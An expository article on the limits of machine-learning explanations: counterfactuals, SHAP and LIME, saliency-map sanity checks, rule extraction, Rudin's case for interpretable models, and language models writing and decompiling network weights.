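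The reason a bank gives a rejected applicant can depend on how it measures distance. Suppose the bank uses the single unit with the output max(0, 0.5 × income − 0.4 × debts − 0.3), with income and debts in tens of thousands of dollars, and approves loans at 0.5. An applicant with an income of $40,000 and debts of $60,000 could qualify with debts of $30,000 or with an income of $64,000. The change in income is smaller in dollars, so by that measure the bank's letter would mention income. But if debts typically vary by $30,000 and incomes by $20,000, the scaled distances are 1.0 for debts and 1.2 for income, and the letter would mention debts, though either reason would be true.

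Wachter and colleagues tried several distance measures on a network with 941 weights that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. Without scaling, some counterfactuals required impossible grade averages of 8.4 or −1.6. With the scaled distance, the counterfactuals left the earlier grades unchanged. The white students in the example needed only a different exam score to get an average prediction, while the two black students needed a higher score and also had to be white.

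This exposed the network's dependence on race, but only in the black students' explanations. A white student who read "if your exam score had been 34.0" could not conclude that race was irrelevant. The method also treats the inputs as independent. An applicant who changes jobs to earn more may lose credit for years with the same employer, so the new application could still fail.

### Two inputs that decide together

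The XOR network, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on, shows what separate contributions leave out. With both inputs off as the baseline, the Shapley formula for x₁ is:

φ₁ = ½ [v(x₁ alone) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(both) − v(x₂ alone)]

| Inputs (x₁, x₂) | Output | Effect of revealing x₁ first | Effect of revealing x₁ second | Value of x₁ | Value of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
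| (1, 1) | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

At (1, 1), switching off either input would change the output from 0 to 1, yet both inputs get a value of zero, as they would in a network that always outputs 0. Sharing the credit differently would not help, because the two values must add up to the difference from the baseline, which is zero, and the inputs play identical roles, so their values must be equal. At (1, 0), x₂ also gets zero, although switching it on would change the output.

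A counterfactual for (1, 1) is "If x₁ had been off, the output would have been 1." It is true, and anyone who can run the network can check it. But it leaves out that switching off x₂ alone would also change the output to 1, and that switching off both inputs would leave it at 0.

The numbers also depend on settings that a reader may never see. If the baseline is the average over all four combinations of inputs, the Shapley values become 0.25 each at (1, 0) and −0.25 each at (1, 1). A LIME-style fit at (1, 1) gives both inputs zero if all four combinations count equally. Leaving out the most distant combination, where both inputs are off, changes the result to −1 each, which is the correct effect of turning that input on while the other is on.

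One remedy is to give credit to groups of inputs. When its inputs are zeros and ones, the XOR network computes x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, so an explanation could list 1 for each input and −2 for the pair. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single inputs cannot represent some very simple functions, and proposes scoring groups instead. But the explanations get longer, since 20 inputs form 190 pairs.

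SHAP can also credit the wrong input. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews cases where exact SHAP scores mislead in this way. Such cases are easy to construct. Suppose a network outputs 1 whenever x₁ is on, 4 when both inputs are off, and 0 when only x₂ is on. If both are on, x₁ makes the output 1 whether or not x₂ is on. But with the average output over the four input combinations as the baseline, SHAP gives x₁ a value of 0 and x₂ a value of −0.5.

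### Explanations that ignore the weights

For images, many methods produce a *saliency map*, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered to the decision. Unlike LIME, most use the network's weights to calculate how the output responds to each pixel. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that if a map reflects what a network learned, destroying the learned weights should change the map. They replaced the weights of an image classifier with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output.

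Maps of the plain gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would affect the output, changed as they should when the network's weights were randomized, and so did maps from GradCAM. Maps from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same even when the whole network was random. With Integrated Gradients, another popular method, the outline of a bird remained visible after several groups of layers were randomized, although the signs of the pixel scores no longer matched those in the original map. Some of the maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without a trained network.

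Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorized more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, so someone judging the map by eye could have accepted it as a sensible explanation.

Later work defended some of the methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the result depends on the task. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided BackProp highlighted that object and passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified, including a version of SHAP for deep networks, produce different maps when the weights are randomized. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a map can change with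 the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

### Which explanation should the bank send?

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

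The team then compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient methods on four datasets. For a network that sorted news articles, they ranked the 11 words that each method rated most important. Most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of these words in the same position. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on patches of photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between two of the gradient methods across single pixels was 0.001. In a follow-up survey, 86% of the responses described either an arbitrary way of choosing between conflicting explanations, such as picking a favourite method, or no way at all.

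Disagreement does not prove that any of the methods is wrong. At (1, 1) in the XOR network, LIME can give −1 where SHAP gives 0, and both numbers are correct because the methods measure different things. But a bank that runs six methods could send the applicant whichever reason is least embarrassing. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training networks so that the methods agree more. This would leave the bank less choice, although methods that agree can still be wrong.

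A more basic problem is that applicants want to know what would happen if they changed something, and they often cannot learn this from SHAP values. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, 2022) proved this for all methods that are *complete* and *linear*, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference from the baseline. It is linear if, when the network adds up separate functions of each input, each input's value depends only on its own function.

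Suppose a network uses only income, and an applicant's output is 0.2 above the average. Completeness then fixes the SHAP value of income at 0.2. A slightly higher income might still raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged, because the network's curve can bend elsewhere to keep the same average. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that the same is true with many inputs, provided the network can represent enough functions made of straight pieces, as ordinary ReLU networks can.

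Someone who sees only the values therefore has no guarantee of doing better than chance at deciding whether raising an input would raise the output. Whatever rule they use, their worst-case success rate on networks where the output would rise, plus their worst-case success rate on networks where it would not, is at most 100%, which is the total a coin toss achieves.

This is a worst-case result, so the team also took networks trained on eight ordinary datasets and checked whether the methods could predict the effect of moving an input by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables of measurements, but no method did well on images.

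SHAP was designed to divide up an output among the inputs, not to predict the effect of changing them, but people use it for such predictions anyway. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the network many times to find out. In their example, if the network's output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether it reacts to small changes in ten inputs, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. A single run can answer an applicant's question about one particular debt.

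### Do explanations improve people's decisions?

Even a complete and accurate explanation can distract people. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model was a weighted sum, simple enough to show in full. In the main versions, some people saw its formula, with either two or eight inputs, and others saw only its predictions, which were the same for everyone.

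People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. They did not follow those predictions more closely, though, even on ordinary apartments where doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

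The second experiment gave the same result with lower prices. In the third, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the groups did not differ significantly. The difference returned in the fourth experiment, but a message pointing out the unusual layout essentially removed it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers in the formula drew people's attention away from the apartment. They also note that seeing the formula let them work out where the model would fail.

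Those participants were members of the public, and professionals might use explanations better. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested eight versions of SHAP on 37 analysts, including professional fraud reviewers, who made 3,735 case reviews. The analysts reviewed some cases without an explanation, for comparison. None of the versions improved the analysts' performance, but the explanations consistently made them more confident. Standard automated measures of explanation quality, such as whether an explanation concentrates on a few inputs, did not predict how clear the analysts found it. The models were logistic regression and a collection of decision trees, so the opacity of neural networks cannot explain these results.

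These results are compatible with LIME's success in the wolf experiment, because the tasks were different. The students had to judge whether a classifier was any good, and they could tell it was not because the explanations highlighted snow in several pictures. The fraud analysts had to decide whether the model was right about a single case. A bank's engineers might therefore find a fault in the credit network by reading a hundred explanations, while a loan officer who reads one becomes more confident but no better at judging whether the decision is right.

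## Can a network be replaced by rules that people can follow?

A bank could look for a short set of rules that covers every applicant, instead of explaining one refusal at a time. It could extract the rules from a trained network, or it could train a readable model instead of a network.

The exact decision tree of a ReLU network is usually far too large to read, so extraction methods search for a smaller set of rules that gives the same answer as the network in most cases. The rules' *fidelity* is the share of cases in which they agree with the network. High fidelity does not guarantee faithfulness, because the rules can produce the same answers in a different way.

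### Questioning the network from outside

In 1995, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced a program called TREPAN. It never looks at the weights. It builds a decision tree by asking the network to classify cases:

1. The network relabels the training examples, so that the tree learns what the network decides, even where the network is wrong.
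2. TREPAN picks the leaf where a new question could most improve fidelity. It multiplies the share of cases that reach each leaf by the share of those on which tree and network disagree. A leaf that receives 40% of cases and gets 20% of them wrong scores 0.08, and comes before a leaf that receives 5% and gets half of them wrong.
3. If fewer than 1,000 examples reach that leaf, TREPAN invents more. It draws a random value for each feature, consistent with the answers that lead to the leaf, and the network labels the results.
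4. It finds the yes-or-no question that best separates the network's decisions, and tries to improve it by adding conditions. The result might be "at least two of these three: a late payment, no savings, under a year in the job".
5. It stops splitting a branch once it is confident that the network treats nearly all the cases there alike. In the experiments, it also stopped when the tree had 15 questions.

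Craven and Shavlik compared these trees with trees that a standard program, C4.5, learned directly from the data:

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions, C4.5 / TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 / 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 / 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155 / 10 |
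| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 / 11.2 |

The extracted trees were smaller and more accurate than C4.5's, probably in large part because C4.5 runs short of examples near the bottom of a tree, while TREPAN can always get more. But a tree can be nearly as accurate as the network and still often give different answers. On promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene, the tree's accuracy was only 3 points below the network's, yet the two gave different answers in one case in seven.

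### What a closer match costs

Using more rules usually brings them closer to the network's decisions. Suppose a network refuses everyone whose debts exceed half their income, and the rules may only compare one feature at a time with a fixed number. A bank could divide incomes from $0 to $100,000 into five equal bands and set a debt limit for each, rising in equal steps from $5,000 in the lowest band to $45,000 in the highest. If applicants are spread evenly over these incomes and over debts from $0 to $50,000, the rules disagree with the network on 5% of them. Cutting this to 1% takes 25 bands, and cutting it to 0.1% takes 250. If the network's limit also varied gradually with age, the bank would need a rule for each combination of income band and age band, or about 625 rules for 1%.

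A richer rule language can avoid this problem, as loops did for the tent map. A single rule about the ratio of debts to income would match the network exactly. TREPAN's "at least m of n" questions help for the same reason. The single question "Are at least 10 of these 20 conditions true?" would otherwise take 184,756 rules, each joining 10 conditions with "and". But Craven and Shavlik warn that in some domains only a very large tree will match the network closely, so limiting the tree's size there also limits its fidelity.

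### A tree that learns from a network

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, thought it better to stop trying to understand networks through their hidden units and instead use a network to train a decision tree. Each branching point in their tree converts a weighted sum of all the pixels into a probability of going right rather than left. Each leaf holds probabilities for the ten digits, which are the same for every image. Since all these numbers can change gradually during training, ordinary network training can adjust the whole tree at once.

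The first tree learned from the true labels of the MNIST digits, and the second from a mixture of those labels and the network's output probabilities. The probabilities contain information that the labels lack. If the network gives a badly written 3 a 20% chance of being an 8, the second tree learns that this image lies close to the border between the two digits.

| Model | Accuracy on new digits | Errors per 10,000 |
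|---|---|---|
| Network | 99.21% | 79 |
| Tree trained on labels alone | 94.45% | 555 |
| Tree trained with the network's help | 96.76% | 324 |

Distilling the network into the tree removed about 40% of the tree's errors, but the tree still made four times as many errors as the network. On a dataset of printed-letter measurements, the distilled tree reached 81.0% accuracy, compared with 95.9% for the group of networks it was trained to imitate.

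To see how the tree classifies a digit, a reader follows eight questions, each with 784 pixel weights. Some sets of weights make sense as pictures. In a smaller tree, one question only had to separate 3s from 8s, and it checked the two places where extra ink would turn a 3 into an 8. But Frosst and Hinton acknowledge that the tree works in a completely different way from the network, so its questions don't explain how the network tells digits apart. They propose using the tree instead of the network, which makes the explanations exact but leads to more errors.

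### Rules about hidden units

Other methods look inside the network. Since the 1990s, programs have searched for the combinations of inputs that switch each unit on, written these as rules, and substituted one layer's rules into the next until only the original inputs were left. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of inputs. DeepRED, a program of this kind from 2016, had handled a network with 15 hidden units. *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* (Geng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that it failed every time on a digit-recognition network with four layers of 256 units.

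Their own method, NeuroLogic, avoids the substitution. For each class, such as the digit 5, it finds the hidden units that matter most and gives each a threshold, so that "unit 35 is above its threshold" is either true or false. It then runs the training examples through the network, records which combinations of true and false occur for each class, and turns each combination into a rule. People look for the meaning of the units only after the rules are made.

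| Task | Network accuracy | Accuracy of rules over hidden units | Rules per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97.64% | 89.38% | about 1,636 |
| Photographs (ResNet-50) | 76.13% | 71.27% | 236 |
| Emotions in tweets (DistilBERT) | 80.59% | 80.58% | 20 to 38 |

These figures show how often the rules are right, not how often they agree with the network. But the digit network's accuracy on the test images is 8.26 percentage points higher than the rules' accuracy, so the two must differ on at least 8.26% of the images. Part of this gap arises because the digit rules give no answer when an image matches the rules for two digits.

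The tweet rules are few and match the network's accuracy, but they describe the last of six layers, by which point the network has done most of its processing. Rules about the first layer were right only 38.92% of the time. A last-layer rule might classify a tweet as sad if units 12 and 40 have high values. A reader would still need an explanation of how the network computes those values from the tweet.

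Replacing a network's units with conditions that people can read reduces accuracy. When Geng and colleagues replaced the digit network's units with checks on the pixels, accuracy fell from 89.38% to 83.44%. For tweets, they replaced the units with words and their positions, such as "sad" at the end of a tweet. The resulting rules for sadness had an F1 score of 0.499, well below a perfect score of 1 (no missed cases and no false alarms) but above the 0.297 of a simple dictionary of emotional words.

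For photographs, the researchers found the parts of an image that a unit depended on, and people named them. One resulting rule was "nose and ears and legs means English springer", which fitted all 892 pictures of that breed. Taken literally, the rule also fits every other dog, and the ImageNet collection contains more than a hundred breeds. The rule leaves out what distinguishes a springer from a beagle, which remains in the network's weights. The names are also inconsistent, as the paper describes unit 1196 in one passage as responding to the surroundings of garbage trucks and in another as responding to the bodies of the trucks.

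### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that decisions about bail, parole or medical treatment should not be based on black box models in the first place. She argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that no separate explanation of a black box can be completely faithful. If it matched the black box everywhere, people could use the explanation and discard the black box. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong about one decision in ten.

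A bank could run the network and the rules on the same applicant and send the explanation only when they agree, but the rules could still reach the network's answer for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, with race as one of the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model could use race to imitate the scores even if COMPAS used only those two factors.

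Rudin also points to practical failures. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge who cannot see the formula may not know to allow for this. Clerks type in more than 130 factors for each score. If each factor has an independent 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of the forms contain at least one error.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) presents a program called CORELS that learns short lists of rules. It minimizes the share of mistakes plus a penalty for each rule. In the COMPAS comparison, the penalty was 0.005, so a further rule had to cut the error on the training data by more than half a percentage point. CORELS can also prove that no other list of the permitted rules scores better. From records in Broward County, Florida, it produced this list:

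```
if age is 18-20 and sex is male:                 predict arrest
else if age is 21-23 and prior offences are 2-3: predict arrest
else if prior offences are more than 3:          predict arrest
else:                                            predict no arrest
```

| | CORELS rule lists | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Age, prior offences, sex | More than 130 factors |
| Formula | Public | Secret |
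| Average accuracy for arrest within two years | 66.5% | 66.0% |

Across the ten test sets, accuracy typically varied by almost 2 points, so the half-point difference is not meaningful. Both models are wrong about a third of the time, and both wrongly flag black defendants much more often than white ones. Readable rules can still be unfair, but a defendant can see that the list flags every man aged 18 to 20, even one with a clean record, and a lawyer can challenge that rule in court.

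COMPAS is a weak stand-in for a neural network, because experts designed it by hand and Rudin thinks people could follow it if the company published it. The comparison shows that secrecy did not make COMPAS more accurate. Rudin's better evidence about complexity comes from a 2018 FICO competition, which asked entrants to predict loan defaults with a black box and then explain it. Readable models predicted defaults just as well. One of them, an *additive model*, won a prize. This kind of model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results.

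Readable models can also help people improve the data. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. But power engineers could criticize the simple model, and their comments led to corrections to the data that helped more than any change of algorithm.

Rudin proposes that regulators forbid black boxes in some high-stakes uses if an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would make companies report how accurate the readable alternatives are. This is easier to enforce because nobody has to decide what counts as "equally accurate", and an applicant refused by a bank could at least learn how much accuracy the bank gained by using a network.

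### Many good models

Rudin explains these results by the *Rashomon effect*, the statistician Leo Breiman's name for the fact that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) argues that if the set of good models is large, it probably contains a simple one.

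Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, gives a geometrical version of the argument. Each possible model is a point in a space, with similar models close together. If the good models fill a large enough region, and simple models are scattered densely enough through the whole space, some simple model must fall inside that region.

Noise in the data increases the number of models that perform about equally well. If 80% of applicants with identical records repay their loans, no model can be right about more than 80% of them. In a test on 1,000 such people, chance alone can move the measured accuracy by 2 or 3 points, so many models will be practically tied. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) adds that noise makes complicated models do worse on new data, which pushes analysts towards simpler types of model, and that a larger share of the simpler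 models perform well.

The argument makes a simple model likely but doesn't guarantee one, and it depends on simple functions being able to approximate the complicated ones closely. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) notes an exception when a complicated function generates the labels without any noise. The tent map repeated twenty times is such a function, and a short list of if-then rules would approximate its million pieces badly.

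The Rashomon effect also means that two equally accurate models can disagree about one applicant, so the bank's choice between them may decide who gets a loan. Rudin welcomes this choice because it lets experts pick a model they understand, but a refused applicant could reasonably call it arbitrary.

### Where short rules fall behind

Even on tables of records, some readable models do much worse than black boxes. *XNNTab* (2025) compares several models on seven datasets by F1 score. On one dataset, logistic regression, which uses a single weighted sum, scored 0.701 and a large collection of decision trees scored 0.716. On a second, the scores were 0.358 and 0.974. A single decision tree reached 0.932 there, so most of the loss came from using only a weighted sum. Rudin similarly criticizes Breiman for judging simple models by linear formulas and the unoptimized trees of the 1980s. But on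 a third dataset, the single tree scored only 0.448, compared with 0.638 for the collection.

A bank may have to try several readable models before it finds a good one. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested 16 methods on 216 datasets. Additive models and short mathematical formulas did best at predicting quantities, but no method was consistently ahead on yes-or-no questions such as whether a borrower will default. Training a black box first and then extracting rules from it can also help. In *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025), sets of 5 to 30 rules taken from a collection of trees predicted better than readable tree models of the same size learned by other methods.

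Neural networks trained in advance on many other tables now outperform CatBoost, a leading program that adds up many decision trees. On one leaderboard in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the best method for each dataset had on average 10.9% less error than CatBoost, but only 2.1% less than the TabPFN-3.5 network. *TabAbax* (2026) ranks 99 methods on 51 datasets, and the same network wins 91.6% of its comparisons with other methods. These results show that powerful methods no longer all perform alike on tables. They also make Rudin's 2025 claim look too strong; she wrote that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems because they can't. But the datasets are not all noisy, and CatBoost is no more readable than a network, so the results do not measure how much accuracy a short rule list would lose.

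One response is to make only the last step of the computation readable. The model in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) predicts with a weighted average of past outcomes, and it nearly matches its opaque counterpart on 55 datasets. A bank could show an applicant which earlier borrowers counted most toward the prediction, but it would be harder to explain why the model scored those borrowers as similar to the applicant.

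Image models raise the same difficulty. Rudin concedes that a short list of pixels does not explain a photograph, and recommends *prototype networks*, which compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. Such a network might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. The explanation is part of the calculation, and accuracy stays close to that of the original network. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) claims that interpretable models can solve even the hardest vision benchmarks. This is true only if "interpretable" includes a deep network that computes which image parts are similar. The explanation shows that two throats matched, but not whether colour, shape or lighting made them match. No short list of rules comes close to the accuracy of these networks on photographs, and Rudin's 2025 paper treats vision and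 language as a separate kind of problem, with little noise, where complex networks dominate.

The most ambitious attempt in language is Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights that the company Guide Labs released in February 2026. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it works. An automated system first labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 concepts. During training, the model had to pass its information through a layer that represents these concepts just before it chose a word. The score of each possible word is then an exact sum:

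score = contributions of named concepts + contributions of unnamed concepts + a remainder

Users can weaken a concept and see how the text changes. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In experiments with smaller models, the penalty from adding the concept layer stayed about constant as the models grew, and more of each prediction passed through the concepts.

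One objection to Steerling-8B, raised in a forum post, is that training a model to match labels could make it look interpretable while the labelled concepts have no effect on its decisions. The exact sum addresses part of this objection, because every contribution changes the score. But a number labelled "medicine" may still carry information about other things. The concept layer holds only 4% of the model's weights. Nearly all the rest belong to an ordinary transformer that computes which concepts apply to a sentence, and the sum does not explain that computation.

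## Can a network be translated back into a program?

Frosst and Hinton's tree imitated a network's answers but reached them in a different way. *Decompiling* is stricter because it means translating a network's weights into readable code that behaves the same way, so that a person who studies the code is also studying the network. An exact list of if-then rules is rarely readable. Whether anyone can produce code that is both exact and readable depends a great deal on where the weights came from. Networks that started out as programs are the easiest to decompile.

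### Programs turned into weights

Researchers have been putting rules into networks since the 1990s. KBANN, a system from 1994, turned a set of logical rules into a network's layout and starting weights (Lehmann, 2026, *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*).

For transformers, the usual starting point is a small programming language called RASP. A transformer handles a text as a row of tokens. Its *attention heads* fetch information from one position in the row to another, and ordinary layers of units then calculate at each position separately. RASP has instructions for both operations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) gives the word "code" as an example, with the tokens c, o, d, e and the positions 0, 1, 2, 3. In simplified notation, a program that reverses a four-letter word is:

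```
source = select(position, 3 - position)
output = fetch(token, source)
```

Position 0 fetches the letter at position 3, position 1 fetches the letter at position 2, and so on, which gives "edoc". Tracr, a 2023 compiler, turns such programs into transformer weights. Each "select" becomes an attention head, and each calculation at a single position becomes a layer of units.

Tracr's developers wanted test cases for methods that explain networks. A researcher who already knows the program can easily check whether a method finds it. But compiled weights look quite different from trained ones. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise in which researchers train a new transformer to carry out the same computation as the compiled one, but with weights that resemble those of an ordinary trained model. For real-world transformers, Tan and colleagues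 know of no established way to obtain a provably correct account of which parts do what. A decompiler that passes every test of this kind could therefore still be wrong about a real model, and researchers would have no known correct answer to check it against.

### Networks that a language model wrote

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and two colleagues at MIT reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that a general-purpose language model could write a network's weights without a compiler, a technique they call *weight-space programming*. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for a network that plays a miniature version of Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Astra returned all 20,486 weights in a single reply, without running any code. The network scored 517 points, while a network of the same design scored 25 after 500 million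 steps of training with PPO, a standard trial-and-error method.

The next day, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute in London started a three-day replication, reported in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026). They obtained networks from Astra that scored 514, 550 and 307. They suspect the PPO network was poorly tuned, which would make Astra look better than it should in the comparison with training. They also asked Astra for networks for two new versions of the game, one mirrored and one upside down. These averaged 515 points, while the network for the standard game scored almost nothing on either version. Astra was therefore not reproducing a network it had seen before.

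Goworek and colleagues then tried to turn the standard Breakout network back into code. They gave the weights, the layout and the game's source code to Astra and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, working separately. The two models could analyze the weights with Python, but their instructions forbade them to run the network or simulate the game. Astra finished in about four minutes and Opus 5.5 in about six. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that the team tested. In outline, they read:

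```
work out which way the ball is moving
predict the column where it will land, after any bounces off the walls
move the paddle towards that column
```

This agrees with the design Astra described when it wrote the network. Two units track the ball's direction and four predict the landing column. Both decompilers also found that no connection leads from the bricks, so the network ignores them. Without any information about the game, the two models produced programs that matched the network's outputs.

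The weights themselves explain why this was so easy:

| | Network written by Astra | Network trained with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that are not zero | 815 of 20,486 | Nearly all |
| Median size of those weights | 10 | 0.08 |
| Largest weight | 1,000 | Below 9 |

Only 6 of the 32 units in the first layer do anything, so a reader has few connections to follow. The large weights turn units into switches. Suppose a unit's output is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as z increases, where z is the weight times (x − 0.5) and x is 0 or 1. With a weight of 1,000, z is −500 or 500, and the output is 0 or 1 to more than 200 decimal places, so a programmer can replace the unit with an "if". With a weight of 0.08, the output is 0.49 or 0.51, a small difference that means little until later units combine it with many others.

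Opus 5.5 also wrote a Breakout network, with smaller weights of 3 and −3 in the units that choose the move. The network translates exactly into rules only for situations that can occur in a game. In an impossible situation, such as a board with two balls, those units can be partly on. To produce clean rules for this network, a decompiler therefore needs information about which inputs are possible, and the weights do not contain it.

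Decompiling worked just as well on networks that played badly. The team also tested networks built by older models. These networks scored 14 points and 1 point, and the programs extracted from them reproduced their mistakes in every state. The match between program and network thus depends on how the network is built.

Lehmann's experiments with 20 unpublished families of puzzle games support this reading. When language models could design their own networks, 93% of the weights they wrote were exactly zero, and 90% of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. Lehmann calls the results "programs in network form". Python programs by the four strongest models succeeded in 97 to 100% of attempts at new levels, while their self-designed networks succeeded in 68 to 90%. Training did not produce networks like these. When Lehmann took designs from the model that wrote the best networks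 and trained them from random starting weights, they succeeded in 1% of attempts. In a separate set of networks with a fixed design, random changes to the weights as small as the first step of further training removed most of the written networks' success.

None of the networks that Goworek and colleagues turned into code had learned from examples. When they showed Astra trained networks, they asked only what game each one played, and the answers were much shallower. For a network trained on Whac-A-Mole, Astra found all nine holes and named the game, but described the player as catching a mole by stepping on it, when the player has to stand still to whack it. For a game in which an asteroid dodges bullets from a spaceship, Astra never identified the ship as the source of the bullets, and answered "Frogger" three times.

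Most of what Astra got right is visible in a simple picture of the first layer's weights. Training leaves small weights on squares of the board where a given object never appears, so the larger weights show where it does. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found something similar with small image networks. The language model recognized familiar patterns in the weights, but Ahmed found no evidence that it could trace an arbitrary network's computation.

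A program with a few rules can play these games well, so the problem lay in the trained networks, which either did not use such a program or had spread it over thousands of small weights.

### Trained networks that found an algorithm

Some trained networks compute something people can write down. The best-known example is *modular addition*, in which numbers start again from zero when they reach a fixed limit. Clocks work this way with a limit of 12, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add with a limit of 113. By studying its weights and internal values, they found that it had learned to turn numbers into angles.

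The same method works on the clock. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them with two formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B

For 9 and 5, the first formula gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5. The second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, which is 2 o'clock. No step subtracts 12, because angles that differ by a full turn have the same cosine and sine.

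To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate a score, the cosine of the angle between that candidate and the sum. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours score 0.87, which is uncomfortably close. With a limit of 113, they would score 0.998. The network solves this by making the same calculation at several speeds of rotation and adding the scores. On the clock, a second hand that moves 150° per hour is enough to show the effect:

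| Candidate | Score at 30° per hour | Score at 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Wrong candidates that score high at one speed tend to score low at the other, so the right answer's lead over the best wrong one grows from 0.13 to 1. Nanda and colleagues found five speeds in their network. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for about 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and removing the other speeds did not worsen its performance.

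A programmer would write this task as `(a + b) % 113`. That line always gives the right answer, but it is not a faithful explanation of the network, which contains no step that adds two numbers and takes a remainder. Predicting how damage to the weights would change the answers requires the version with the cosines.

Early in training, the same network had memorized the examples and got nearly all other sums wrong. Decompiling it then would probably have produced something close to a table of the memorized answers, even though its layout was the same as it was later and the task had a one-line solution.

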